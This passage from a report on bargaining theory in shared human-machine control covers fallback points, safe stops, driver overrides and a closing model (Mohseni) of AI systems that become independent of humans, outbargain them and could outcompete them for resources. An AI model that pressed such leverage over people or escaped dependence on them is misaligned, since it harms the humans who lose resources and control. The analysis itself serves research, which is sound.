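- The highest payoff for the worse-off partner is 2, from the right turn.
- The highest product is 4.5, from a fair coin between the two turns, which is worth (3, 1.5).

Stastny and colleagues find the same three-way split in their asymmetric concert game. A driver who favors the greatest total payoff and a system trained to protect the worse-off partner can therefore each insist on a defensible outcome and end up with (0, 0), even if neither is greedy or misinformed.

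Impartial standards exclude some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues note that no impartial standard favours (1, 11) over (15, 10), since (1, 11) has a lower total, greater inequality and a lower minimum. But several reasonable candidates often remain.

One test of learning systems that follow different standards uses a game in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins require both players to cooperate, and others are private, available to only one of them. Always taking the cooperative coins produces the highest total but benefits one player more. A standard that also takes inequality into account lets the disadvantaged player take a private coin now and then. A partner trained only on the total would treat this as a breach and punish it.

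Standard learning methods that promote cooperation failed in such games when the players' standards differed. Stastny and colleagues built agents that can switch between standards, and these cooperated significantly more. Some failures remained because an agent that will adopt its partner's standard can work with more partners but is also easier to exploit, since a partner can insist on whichever standard gives it the highest reward. The players in these small games were programs that knew each other's rewards. A driver and a car have less information about each other, so they would probably have at least as much trouble telling a different idea of fairness from bad faith.

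The same kind of dispute can arise over the fallback even when both partners accept the same solution. At the original junction, suppose the system's manufacturer thinks the fair starting point is driving straight on, which is worth (3, 3), while the driver thinks it is steering by hand, which is worth (5, 1). Applied correctly, Nash's solution gives (6, 6) from the manufacturer's starting point and (8, 4) from the driver's.

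A driver and a car could negotiate over their fallback first, but they would then need another fallback in case that negotiation failed. Zlotkin and Rosenschein warn of a similar regress when a protocol gives one agent a special role. The agents need a second protocol to assign the role, and if that one is also asymmetric, they need a third. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this regress by preferring protocols that treat all agents alike, which is possible because their agents have the same abilities and could swap places. A driver and a car cannot swap places, so a symmetric protocol does not guarantee them symmetric fallbacks.

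## Opposed control and letting go as fallbacks in physical tasks

When a person and a robot hold the same object and cannot agree where to put it, both may keep pushing, or one may let go. Engineers can often calculate where the object ends up in each case and how much effort each partner spends. Either outcome could therefore provide a disagreement point d without either partner having to accept a default in advance.

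The calculation treats shared control as a game. Each partner chooses an input, such as a force, and has a cost, usually the squared distance from its own target plus the square of its own effort. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, so a partner's gain from an agreement is its cost at the disagreement point d minus its cost under the agreement. An agreement can bring the partners to an efficient solution, while without one they may end up at a non-cooperative equilibrium, where each partner's input is a best reply to the other's.

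Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, compute both kinds of solution for a robot arm that a person moves by hand. The forces act over time, so each cost is a total over the whole movement, and a strategy is a rule that sets the force from the current position and speed. Finding the equilibrium means solving two equations together, because each partner's best rule depends on the other's. Finding an efficient solution is easier, because it minimises a single weighted sum:

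αJ_H + (1 − α)J_R

Here J_H and J_R are the costs of the person and the robot, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person's cost. Each α gives a different efficient solution, so the partners' bargaining problem is to choose α.

### When both keep pushing

A constructed example leaves out time. An object starts at 0 and moves to x = u_H + u_R, where u_H and u_R are the forces of the person and the robot. The person wants it at 1 and the robot wants it at −1:

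J_H = (x − 1)² + u_H²

J_R = (x + 1)² + u_R²

Given the robot's force, the person's cost is lowest when u_H = 1 − x. Given the person's force, the robot's cost is lowest when u_R = −1 − x. Adding the two equations gives x = −2x, so x = 0, u_H = 1 and u_R = −1. The object does not move, and each partner exerts a force of 1, misses its target by 1 and has a cost of 2.

Minimising the weighted sum over both forces gives the efficient solutions:

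x = (2α − 1)/(1 + α(1 − α)), with u_H = (1 − α)x and u_R = αx

The partners never push in opposite directions in any efficient solution. The partner whose cost has the larger weight pushes less.

In this notation, Nash's product of gains is (d_H − J_H)(d_R − J_R), where d_H and d_R are the costs at d. At the maximum, a small move along the efficient edge raises one gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other. The weighted sum of costs stays constant during such a move, so α must satisfy

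α(d_H − J_H) = (1 − α)(d_R − J_R)

If the fallback is that both keep pushing, d is (2, 2) and the condition holds at α = 0.5. Both forces are then zero, the object stays at x = 0, where it was when both were pushing, and the costs are (1, 1).

### When the robot lets go

If the robot lets go, the person moves the object alone and minimizes their own cost at x = 0.5. The fallback costs are (0.5, 2.25), and the condition for Nash's solution holds at an α of about 0.73. The object then goes to about 0.38, and the costs are about (0.40, 1.98). The gains are about 0.10 and 0.27, and each gain multiplied by its weight is about 0.075. The robot supplies nearly three quarters of the force, moving the object away from its own target, and in return the person accepts a position short of 0.5.

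Letting go is not the robot's best reply, because when the person pushes with 0.5, the robot could halve its cost to 1.125 by pushing back with 0.75. It will therefore let go only if its designer has programmed it to. Compared with the pushing contest, letting go raises the robot's cost by 0.25 and lowers the person's by 1.5. Committing to let go is roughly the reverse of a threat, since it strengthens the other side's bargaining position.

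The fallback also limits which weights both partners could accept. Any α from about 0.27 to 0.73 leaves both at least as well off as in the pushing contest. If the robot would let go instead, the range is only about 0.68 to 0.77. An even weighting, which might look neutral, would then double the person's cost from 0.5 to 1.

Partners can fail to cooperate in other ways. Na and Cole's *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction* models a driver and a collision-avoidance system that steer towards different paths. In one version, each ignores the other's steering. In another, the driver knows how the system responds and plans around that response, which makes the driver the leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The table applies these versions to the pushing example.

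| If the partners do not agree | Costs at d | Agreed position | Agreed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both push, each responding to the other | (2, 2) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Each plans as if alone | (1.25, 1.25) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| The person leads and the robot responds | (1.8, 1.28) | −0.10 | (1.21, 0.82) |
| The robot lets go | (0.5, 2.25) | 0.38 | (0.40, 1.98) |
| The person lets go | (2.25, 0.5) | −0.38 | (1.98, 0.40) |
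| Both let go | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |

A person who leads does better in the contest but worse in the bargain. They push with 0.6 instead of 1, so the robot pushes less too. Both save effort, but the robot benefits more, which gives it the stronger fallback.

If the object starts halfway between the two targets and stays there when both let go, the result is already efficient and there is nothing to negotiate. A heavy panel, however, would fall. *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, by Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, describes a typical task in which the robot cannot hold the object alone, and the person may not be able to either. Letting go must then mean that the robot keeps bearing its share of the weight but stops steering.

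In a steer-by-wire car, where software combines the steering commands of the driver and the automation, letting go can mean changing the weights given to those commands. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) analyzes the two extremes. If the automation's weight is zero, the driver steers manually. If the driver's weight is zero, the driver's best input is also zero, because turning the wheel takes effort and has no effect on the car.

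### Why security levels do not help

If force is unbounded, the robot can push hard enough to raise the person's cost above any number, and the person can do the same to the robot. Neither can guarantee itself a finite cost, so their security levels can't serve as the disagreement point d for measuring gains.

Limits on force make the security levels finite but not sensible. If the robot can push with a force of up to F, and F is at least 1, the person can guarantee a cost of at most F² + 1 by pushing with a force of 1. If the robot's limit is 10 and the person's is 2, the security levels are 101 for the person and 5 for the robot. Nash's solution then puts the object at about −0.86, with costs of about 4.1 for the person and 0.02 for the robot. The person would be better off in the pushing contest, where their cost is 2. The robot gets this favorable bargain because it has a powerful motor,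 even though it has no reason to use that power in the contest.

### Studies that use cooperative game theory

*A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach* (2025) lists ways to divide control of a car based on functions, rules, control theory and games. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) classifies the game models as non-cooperative or cooperative. But a cooperative model does not necessarily include a bargain, because a designer can choose α, minimise the weighted sum and get an efficient solution without checking whether either partner would do better by refusing it.

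In their simulations of the reaching task, Franceschi and colleagues set α in advance. The person's target was one metre away and the robot's half a metre. Both partners kept exerting force at the non-cooperative equilibrium, while under cooperation their efforts fell to zero once they reached the shared target. But cooperation lowered the person's cost only when α was above 0.6. If the equilibrium were the fallback, a person would have no reason to accept an even weighting.

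In these simulations, however, the fallback equilibrium depends on α, the weight that the partners would be bargaining over. α also sets the weight each partner gives its target in the non-cooperative model, so changing it changes how each partner fares if they fail to agree.

The effort penalty that the designer chooses for the robot also affects the outcome. When the researchers lowered this penalty, the final position stayed the same under cooperation but changed under non-cooperative control. In the pushing example, halving the penalty moves the equilibrium from 0 to −0.25 and Nash's agreement from 0 to about −0.20, both in the robot's favor.

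In the role-arbitration study, Franceschi and colleagues mention the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions as ways to choose α, but use fuzzy rules instead, which turn graded conditions such as "close" and "far" into a number. The rules set α low when the robot is near an obstacle, the edge of its workspace, the final target or a posture that restricts its movement, and give the person more weight otherwise. Franceschi and colleagues call α "the solution to the Bargaining problem", although the rules do not compare either partner's cost with a fallback. When α is below 0.5, the robot switches to non-cooperative control and pulls the object back towards its planned path. The robot therefore uses opposed control to take the lead, although it could have served as the fallback if bargaining failed.

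Setting α by rule also makes the result depend on the units of cost. If an engineer doubles the person's costs in the pushing example and leaves α at 0.5, the object moves from 0 to about 0.27.

In the cooperative version of Na and Cole's steering model, each controller adds the other's path error to its own cost function. The result minimises the sum of both costs with given weights, which is the utilitarian solution. In later simulations in *Modelling of a Human Driver's Interaction with Vehicle Automated Steering* (Na and Cole, 2019), a driver follows their own path better by pursuing their own interest more strongly within the shared goal. Presumably a driver who only pretended to care more about their own path would get a similar advantage.

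Dai, Zong and colleagues (2023) use Nash's solution to divide steering authority between the driver and the steering system in *A Bargaining Game-Based Human-Machine Shared Driving Control Authority Allocation Strategy*. They report that both sides benefit and that the driver's workload falls. Their abstract does not specify what either side gets if they reach no agreement. Leaving the disagreement point d out of the product of utilities would amount to setting it at the arbitrary zero of each utility scale.

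Another cooperative design, *cooperative game theory based robust shared lateral control*, bases the weights on the car's distance from the centre of its permitted range. The table compares the six studies.

| Study | Disagreement point | Source of the weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franceschi and colleagues, reaching task | None | Researchers' preset values | Simulations and tests with a trained person: position, force, cost |
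| Franceschi and colleagues, role arbitration | None | Fuzzy rules | Five participants: force, collisions, overreach, accuracy |
| Na and Cole, collision avoidance | None | Given path and effort weights | Simulated steering |
| Na and Cole, automated steering | Not specified in the abstract | Values varied between simulations | Simulated steering and path following |
| Dai and colleagues | Not specified in the abstract | Nash's solution | Simulation and a test bench with a driver |
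| *cooperative game theory based robust shared lateral control* | Not specified in the abstract | The car's lateral position | Driver model fitted to measured steering torque and angle |

### Whether people play the equilibrium

An equilibrium predicts the outcome of a failed negotiation well only if people actually play it. According to *Limited Information Shared Control* (2022), there is widespread experimental evidence that they do so in physical interaction. Franceschi and colleagues review more mixed results in the reaching study. Individuals tended towards the cooperative solution, while pairs tended towards the equilibrium on average. When six drivers dealt with an active steering system, a non-cooperative model described three of them better than a model of ordinary optimal control did. The role-arbitration study appears to cite the same experiment to support the non-cooperative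 model in general.

The experimenters did not let the pairs communicate. By contrast, partners whose talks have just failed have exchanged offers and may push harder out of annoyance or give way out of politeness. In the reaching-task tests, the non-cooperative robot's constant pulling caused oscillations because the person did not behave exactly as the model assumed. The cooperative model fitted the person's measured forces better, but this person had trained with the controllers and knew how the robot would behave. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) combines an equilibrium model with estimates of how a boundedly rational person behaves during the task.

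To compute d, the robot must know the person's cost function, even if the person plays the equilibrium. *Limited Information Shared Control* assumes that the robot cannot measure the person's target. In the reaching tests, the researchers gave the robot the target and estimated the person's other cost parameters from behaviour. They warn that these costs differ between people and tasks, and possibly over a work shift. The role-arbitration study used the same average values for all five participants, on the grounds that α affects the robot's behaviour much more. This is reasonable for a controller that sets α by rules, but it would be less so if the robot bargained over α, because the person's costs would then help determine it.

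The pushing example has only one equilibrium, but many physical tasks have several. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, study a person and a robot who pick up separate objects in the same space. In one equilibrium the person goes first, and in another the robot does. If each acts on the equilibrium that favours it, they may collide. The robot therefore uses a social norm and the person's earlier movements to estimate which equilibrium the person is playing. In tests with a simulated person, this more than halved the number of collisions compared with the best alternative. "The equilibrium" would be an ambiguous fallback here unless the partners also had a rule for who goes first.

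Shared safety limits raise a similar question. *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) models a person and a robot who must jointly avoid obstacles, and allows the equilibrium to divide the responsibility unequally. Someone has to choose that division before the equilibrium costs can serve as d. *General Framework for the Optimization of the Human-Robot Collaboration Decision-Making Process* (Hani Daniel Zakaria, Lengagne and colleagues, 2021) uses an equilibrium to plan a robot's moves in an assembly game where the partners take turns, rather than as a fallback.

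Letting go requires a simpler forecast, because the robot has to predict only what the person will do alone. The role-arbitration experiments suggest how well it works, because they included manual guidance, a comparison controller in which the robot follows the person without steering. When participants had to reach an extra point that the robot did not know about, manual guidance was about as accurate as the game-based controller. When participants could see an obstacle that the robot did not know about, they avoided it, but two of them moved the arm too far and triggered an emergency stop. When only the robot knew about a virtual obstacle, participants using manual guidance ran into it, so letting go is a poor fallback when the robot has safety information that the person lacks.

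These experiments do not test a real dispute, because participants were asked to let the robot lead whenever they sensed it taking control. Watching a person work alone does not fully reveal d either. The robot can see where the object ends up and calculate its own cost, but the person's cost remains uncertain. In the pushing example, someone who stops at 0.5 may want to reach 1 but mind the effort, or may want exactly 0.5 and not mind the effort. In the second case, their cost is already zero and no agreement can improve on it.

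## Safe stops, manual control and preset authority as fallbacks

A designer can prescribe what the car does if the driver and the driving system still disagree at the deadline, even without the driver's binding consent to a fallback. The car can stop, hand the driving to the driver, drive on by itself, or follow the choice of the partner that has decision authority, the right to settle a remaining disagreement. Each outcome has a value for both partners, so each can serve as the disagreement point d.

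The table applies these fallbacks to the constructed junction example, where a left turn is worth 10 to the driver and 2 to the system, and a right turn is worth 4 to the driver and 8 to the system. Turning left by hand takes effort, which lowers the turn's value to the driver by 1.

| Fallback | Payoffs at d | Nash's solution | Partner it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop, driver in a hurry | (0, 4) | (4, 8) | System |
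| Safe stop, traffic behind | (4, 0) | (8, 4) | Driver |
| Driver alone | (9, 2) | (9.5, 2.5) | Driver |
| Automation alone | (4, 8) | (4, 8) | System |
| Driver's choice prevails | (10, 2) | (10, 2) | Driver |
| System's choice prevails | (4, 8) | (4, 8) | System |

A driver with preset authority gets the left turn without having to steer. If the fallback is manual driving, the partners still have a little to bargain over, because an agreement saves the driver effort. If the driver can take manual control only by ending the negotiation permanently, manual driving is an outside option and just sets a minimum of 9 for the driver's payoff.

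One party can drive the car while another makes the decisions. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues distinguish control of the car from authority and responsibility. In a partly automated car, for example, the system steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. "The driver takes over" therefore does not fully specify a fallback.

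### From takeover request to standstill

*Minimal risk condition* (2020), a definition from the British standards body BSI, describes a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot complete a trip. An earlier version, from January that year, referred to a state in which a collision is as unlikely as possible. The later definition is weaker, since a stop can reduce one risk without being the safest option.

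In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which use the term *mitigated risk condition*. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a supplier of vehicle-security software, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user, a person who must resume driving on request, from systems that do not. With a fallback user, the sequence is as follows:

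1. The system asks the user to resume driving, for instance because the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle.
2. The system checks that the user is ready before it transfers control.
3. A user who is ready drives on by hand.
4. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the car brings itself to a mitigated risk condition.

According to UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these rules, an older regulation on automated lane keeping requires on-board displays to suspend films and other distractions as soon as the system issues a request for the driver to take over. This is meant to get the driver's attention.

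The 2026 rules determine when the car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Under the guidance, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, but it might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway, or at the nearest parking spot. These outcomes can have very different payoffs, so "safe stop" does not identify a single disagreement point d.

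UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. BSI's examples of reasons for a stop are mechanical breakdown, system failure, leaving the conditions the system can handle, and a driver who fails to respond. None of these is a dispute about where to go. According to AUTOCRYPT, the driving task in the UN rules excludes the choice of destination and route. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules also leave out assisted systems. Many of the cars in which a person and a machine steer together are assisted systems.

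Treating the stop as a disagreement point is therefore an interpretation. It fits best when an alert driver hears the request to take over and refuses, because that driver is choosing between driving by hand and sitting in a stationary car. The car stops in the same way for a sleeping driver, who has not refused anything.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stop in a traffic lane is meant to prevent a crash but can cause one. This danger grows with speed, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment that raised the maximum speed for automated lane keeping to 130 km/h.

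Suppose the junction is a motorway fork with no shoulder, and stopping in the lane is worth −50 to each partner. Nash's solution is then (6, 6), the same as when the fallback was driving straight on. If the stop is instead worth −55 to the system, the driver gets 8.5 and the probability of a left turn is three quarters. If it is worth −45 to the system, the driver gets only 4 and the probability is zero. An error of a tenth in estimating the harm from a possible collision can therefore determine the outcome of the bargain.

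If the designer included the safety of people in the cars behind in the system's objective, and the driver thinks only of the appointment ahead, the system has the weaker bargaining position as a result. The stop is also hard to believe as a fallback unless the designer has committed the system to it, because a left turn is worth 2 to the system and stopping is worth −50.

SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body that grades levels of vehicle automation, would clarify that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. A system could still fail to reach one. The rationale in another SAE proposal, *ADS* (2026), notes that the UN text neither defines an unsafe location nor requires manufacturers to report a stop in one. A car could therefore reach what the rules call a mitigated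 risk condition and still be in danger.

### When the driver can no longer drive

Manual control is a useful fallback only while the driver can drive. *Examining Psychological Conflict-Handling Strategies for Highly Automated Vehicles to Resolve Legal User-Vehicle Conflicts* (Stampf, Colley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on what happens when automation takes drivers "out of the loop". In the short term, drivers become less aware of the situation around them and may steer unsteadily after taking over, and in the long term they lose skill.

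Losing skill also weakens the driver's bargaining position, even if the driver never takes the wheel. Suppose that after years of automated driving, a left turn by hand is worth only 5 to the driver because it has become slow and stressful. The disagreement point moves from (9, 2) to (5, 2), and Nash's solution moves from (9.5, 2.5) to (7.5, 4.5). A manufacturer whose cars discourage practice would gradually shift the bargain in its system's favor.

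The effect reverses if poor driving endangers others and the system's objective includes this danger. If manual driving is worth −3 to the system, d is (5, −3) and the agreement is (10, 2), which means the car always turns left. The driver's incompetence then helps the driver as a threat would, although the driver has not chosen it as one.

Manual control can become impossible. A driver whose eyesight has failed cannot drive home after dark, even if the designer specified manual control as the fallback. The remaining fallbacks are to stop or to let the automation drive alone, and the automation can drive alone only in conditions it can handle.

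Altendorf and colleagues recommend that the driver and the automation each be able, in principle, to do the whole driving task alone. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies" of automation, which describes how performance can fall when people are left with only monitoring and the tasks that machines cannot do. This recommendation would keep both manual and automated driving available as fallbacks. However, it depends on the driver being able to drive without help, which a car designer can encourage but not ensure.

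### Drivers who overrule the car

Stampf and colleagues tested whether a car can persuade a driver to obey the speed limit. In a virtual-reality simulator, 36 participants had to collect a birthday cake from a bakery that would close in two minutes. The car would keep to the 60 km/h limit and arrive a minute late. Participants could raise its target speed with buttons or take over driving completely.

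The first time a participant tried to exceed the limit, the car responded with one of 11 spoken messages, such as an explanation, a polite appeal, a joke or a threat to report the driver. It then asked for confirmation. If the participant pressed the button again, the car drove faster. In a twelfth condition, the car did not object. Each participant drove once under every condition, for a total of 432 drives.

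Participants tried to override the car in all 432 drives, and kept to the limit in only five. None of the messages significantly reduced the average top speed. Participants mostly used the buttons to override the car, and took over fully in only 39 drives (about 9 per cent). The threat produced nine takeovers in 36 drives, compared with three when the car made no objection and one when it explained the risk of a fine. Participants also found the threat less acceptable than almost all the other messages.

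The fallback in this experiment was the driver's own choice, which took two presses of a button. A participant who wanted the cake lost almost nothing by refusing, so bargaining theory predicts that persuasion will have little effect unless it changes what the participant wants. The results fit that prediction but do not test it, because every condition had the same fallback. Participants also faced no risk of a real fine or crash, and their average age was 26.

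Stampf and colleagues describe an experiment by Marcel Woide and colleagues that varied what drivers could do when they objected to an overtaking manoeuvre. In one design the driver could not intervene and the car overtook anyway. In another the driver could make the car abort the manoeuvre with the brake pedal or a touch button, and in a third the driver could take over completely. Participants preferred the abort option, which gave them about as much sense of control as a full takeover. Authority over a single decision may therefore give drivers much of what they value in manual control. Stampf and colleagues point out, though, that the driver and the car in this scenario had the same underlying interests, unlike a driver who wants to speed in a car that obeys the limit.

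### Negotiated task allocation

A machine can also keep the authority itself and justify its decision when people object. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024), in *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?*, designed an AI system that divides tasks among a team of people by simulating a negotiation. The system makes the first proposal. If anyone rejects it, the turn passes to the next member, who proposes whichever remaining allocation is best for them. This continues until everyone accepts or no allocations are left.

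The model has no separate conflict deal. The allocation at the end of the list limits how long anyone can hold out, and the system works backwards from it to find a proposal that everyone should accept at the start. This requires knowing how burdensome each task is for each person. The model also assumes that people cannot refuse all work, which excludes the most obvious way for a human team to fail.

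In one example, two people share five tasks, and the system gives one of them tasks 2 and 5. That person objects and asks to do only task 5. The system explains that the others would reject this request, a further proposal would also fail, and the person would end up with tasks 2, 4 and 5, which is worse than accepting the original two.

Zahedi and colleagues asked participants to imagine being in such teams and choose between the system's allocation and alternatives. The table shows how many chose the system's allocation as fair.

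| Scenario | Participants | Chose the system's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking a restaurant meal | 38 students | 84.2% |
| Class project | The same 38 students | 86.4% |
| Writing a research paper | 40 graduate students | 55% |

Participants who rejected the allocation received an explanation instead of a new proposal. In the cooking and class-project scenarios, they found the simulated negotiation more convincing than either a full list of everyone's costs or a bare statement that their alternative would fail. Few people rejected the allocation in those scenarios, so these ratings come from a small group.

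A rejection therefore leads to another offer in the model, whereas in the study the system's choice effectively prevailed even after a rejection. The participants did not have to do the work, so their answers do not show whether they would have complied.

Most of those who objected chose the alternative that the model had predicted would be best for them, which suggests that a system can anticipate some objections. In separate simulations, people who underestimated their colleagues' costs were more likely to think they could get a better deal and reject a proposal. Some people may therefore hold out because they misjudge what others will accept, and an explanation can correct that. An explanation would not have helped with the speeding drivers, since nearly all of them knew the limit.

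### The four fallbacks compared

| Fallback | Can it happen at that moment? | Can the car estimate both payoffs? | Whom does it favour? | Who is tempted to hold out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Only if the car can reach a safe place | Poorly, because they depend on the place and the driver's plans | The partner that loses less by stopping | The same partner |
| Driver alone | Only if the driver is alert and able | Its own fairly well, the driver's effort poorly | A skilled driver | A skilled driver |
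| Automation alone | Only in conditions the system can handle | Its own well, the driver's loss poorly | The system | The system, if its designer allows it |
| One partner's choice prevails | Yes, if the choice is feasible and the other partner cannot block it | Its own well, the driver's only roughly | The partner with authority | The partner with authority |

Stopping is the only fallback that does not fix in advance whose choice prevails, but it is unavailable in some of the places where a dispute is most urgent. A designer might therefore combine fallbacks, for example by having the car stop if it can do so safely and follow the driver's choice otherwise. This combination creates a new reason to delay. Before the last lay-by, a driver in a hurry faces d = (0, 4) and gets 4 from the bargain. After it, the driver's choice prevails and is worth 10, so the driver gains by prolonging the argument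 until the car has passed the lay-by.

A designer can remove this incentive by fixing the fallback when the dispute begins, provided that fallback will still be safe at the deadline. The designer could also give the driver authority throughout, which makes the driver's advantage explicit and avoids the argument.

### Who should have the final say

*Let's Negotiate with Automation* (Kim, Van Grondelle and colleagues, 2022), a workshop proposal, starts from the position that the driver and the car are not equal negotiators, because the car has to persuade a driver who does not have to negotiate. It offers no data, but there are good reasons for giving people final authority. A person who remains responsible for the car should be able to decide what it does. The car can also be wrong, for example by misreading a speed sign in bad weather or when something partly covers it. Stampf and colleagues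 also report that research repeatedly finds that people accept automation more readily when they keep their autonomy and control.

Human authority also has a practical advantage, because drivers who can change one decision have less reason to take over the whole task, and takeovers are risky. Stampf and colleagues therefore suggest letting drivers influence the car to some extent even beyond the legal limit, but they leave open how far the law should allow this.

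Speeding also shows why there should be exceptions. Pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk without a say in the bargain, so the driver's consent does not settle whether the choice is acceptable. Drivers may also tolerate exceptions when the danger is clear, since Stampf and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people were more willing to accept a car that blocked or overrode them in safety-critical situations. A driver who is asleep or incapacitated cannot exercise authority.

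Kim and colleagues give a broader reason to trust the machine, citing a figure that human factors contribute to 95 per cent of road accidents. But the figure does not show how many of those accidents a machine with authority would prevent, or how many new ones it would cause. It supports exceptions for specific dangers where the machine has proved more reliable, but only weakly supports giving the machine the final say in general.

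The simplest way to make such an exception is to remove the dangerous manoeuvre from the feasible set before any negotiation and let the driver choose freely among the rest. For example, a car might refuse to turn into oncoming traffic but follow the driver's preference between two safe roads. This works only if the driver cannot perform the excluded manoeuvre another way. If the car rejects a request for more speed but still allows a full takeover, manual driving becomes the fallback, and the driver can speed by hand.

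## The fallback compared with the situation before cooperation

Manual work can be worth less to a person after years with an automated partner than it was before the partner arrived. Suppose the technician in the furniture example earned 6 an hour by hand before the workshop bought the robot. The technician has since lost practice and the workshop has sold the hand tools, so manual work is now worth only 1 an hour. The payoffs from any efficient arrangement still sum to 10. The robot gets 0 during a dispute, so if the technician works by hand, d is (1, 0) and Nash's solution is (5.5, 4.5). The technician should accept 5.5 because the alternative is 1, but 5.5 is less than the 6 the technician earned before the robot came.

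The technician's past earnings of 6 an hour are only an estimate of the no-interaction baseline, which is what a party would have had without the other. If demand for hand-assembled furniture had collapsed, the technician would be earning less than 6 today even without the robot.

In this example, the technician gets 5 plus half of their disagreement payoff, so the agreement falls short of a baseline of 6 whenever manual work is worth less than 2. If the baseline were below 5, the agreement could never fall short of it.

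### Humans and AI as two bargainers

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) finds the same gap in a model of whole populations, where humans and AI systems divide one unit of resources. The model tests whether mutual dependence will keep humans better off than before AI, even if the AI does not care about them. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism, and they measure the benefit against how each species would do without the other. Bargaining, however, guarantees a party only its disagreement payoff.

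If humans get a share x of the resources, their payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline b_H is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises s, which means that humans can reach the baseline with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. If s is 3, they need a third.

If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their baseline, perhaps in a fight or because the AI outcompetes them for land and energy:

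d_H = (1 − δ)b_H

With δ = 0.3, the humans' disagreement payoff d_H is about 0.442, the same as they would get from an agreement giving them a share of about 0.195. A share of 0.25 would give them about 0.528, which is better than no agreement but worse than their situation before AI.

The AI produces κ per unit of resources if humans get at least a share x̄, the amount that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity drops to a fraction θ of that. θ therefore measures the AI's independence from humans, from 0 for full dependence to 1 for none. Without humans the AI would have all the resources but produce only κθ. An AI that doesn't care about humans gains from cooperation only if the human share is at least x̄ and

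κ(1 − x) > κθ, so x < 1 − θ

Humans gain over their baseline only if x is above x_h. Mohseni's first result combines these conditions. Some share leaves both sides above their baselines if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out because a more capable AI gains more from cooperation but would also produce more alone. The table applies the result to hypothetical cases with s = 3, x̄ = 0.05 and δ = 0.3.

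| AI's independence θ | Upper limit on the human share | Human payoff at that limit | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.835 | Some above the human baseline, some below |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.593 | All below the human baseline |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.259 | None, so humans get 0.442 |

In the first case, the outcome depends on bargaining power. Mohseni uses the weighted version of Nash's solution, with p as the AI's power. Humans get about 0.670 if the two sides have equal power and about 0.553 if p is 0.8. Their payoff falls below their baseline once p exceeds about 0.61, and it approaches the disagreement payoff of 0.442 as p approaches 1.

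Even an AI that depends heavily on human input may not have to give much in return. If several identical groups of people can supply the input, they compete by accepting less until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

The AI can also end up between its fallback and its baseline. Suppose θ is 0.7 and a breakdown would let humans reduce the AI's output by a tenth of its full potential. The AI would then accept a human share of up to 0.4, so humans could get more than the third they need. But at any share between a third and 0.4, the AI produces less than the 0.7κ it would have produced if humans did not exist. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, since the AI would be better off without humans.

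### What the model assumes

When θ is 0.4, the AI's output jumps from about 0.38κ to 0.95κ as the human share reaches 0.05. This jump can make the feasible set non-convex, and Nash's axioms then no longer single out the product of gains. Mohseni maximises the product anyway and calls this a modelling choice. The first result does not depend on this choice, because it concerns only whether a suitable share exists. The jump does not affect the worked example either, where humans would refuse any share below 0.195.

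As a further check, Mohseni compared three solutions at 512 combinations of parameters. Exchange alone left both sides above their baselines in 36 per cent of cases under Nash's solution, 39 per cent under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 59 per cent under the egalitarian solution. The egalitarian figure means little, because that solution depends on the units of payoff and the two sides' payoffs have no common unit.

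The argument that human bargaining positions will worsen assumes that more capable AI is more independent, has more bargaining power and can make a breakdown worse for humans. It also assumes that any loss humans can impose shrinks relative to what the AI produces. Mohseni states that these are premises, not results derived from the model. The AI's baseline also does not account for the fact that the AI would not exist if people had not built it.

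Alignment, the weight α that the AI puts on the human payoff, can replace exchange. If the AI is fully independent, both sides can be above their baselines only if α is greater than

κx_h/(κx_h + b_H)

When x_h is one third, this bound is about 0.84 for κ = 10 and 0.98 for κ = 100. The bound rises towards 1 only if the AI has what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. In simulated cases where humans were in a weak position, the median α required was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 when the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability.

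Mohseni answers several objections:

- Competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share, but only up to 1 − θ.
- Comparative advantage means that humans can add something even if AI is better at every task. But what they add has to exceed x_h, the share they need.
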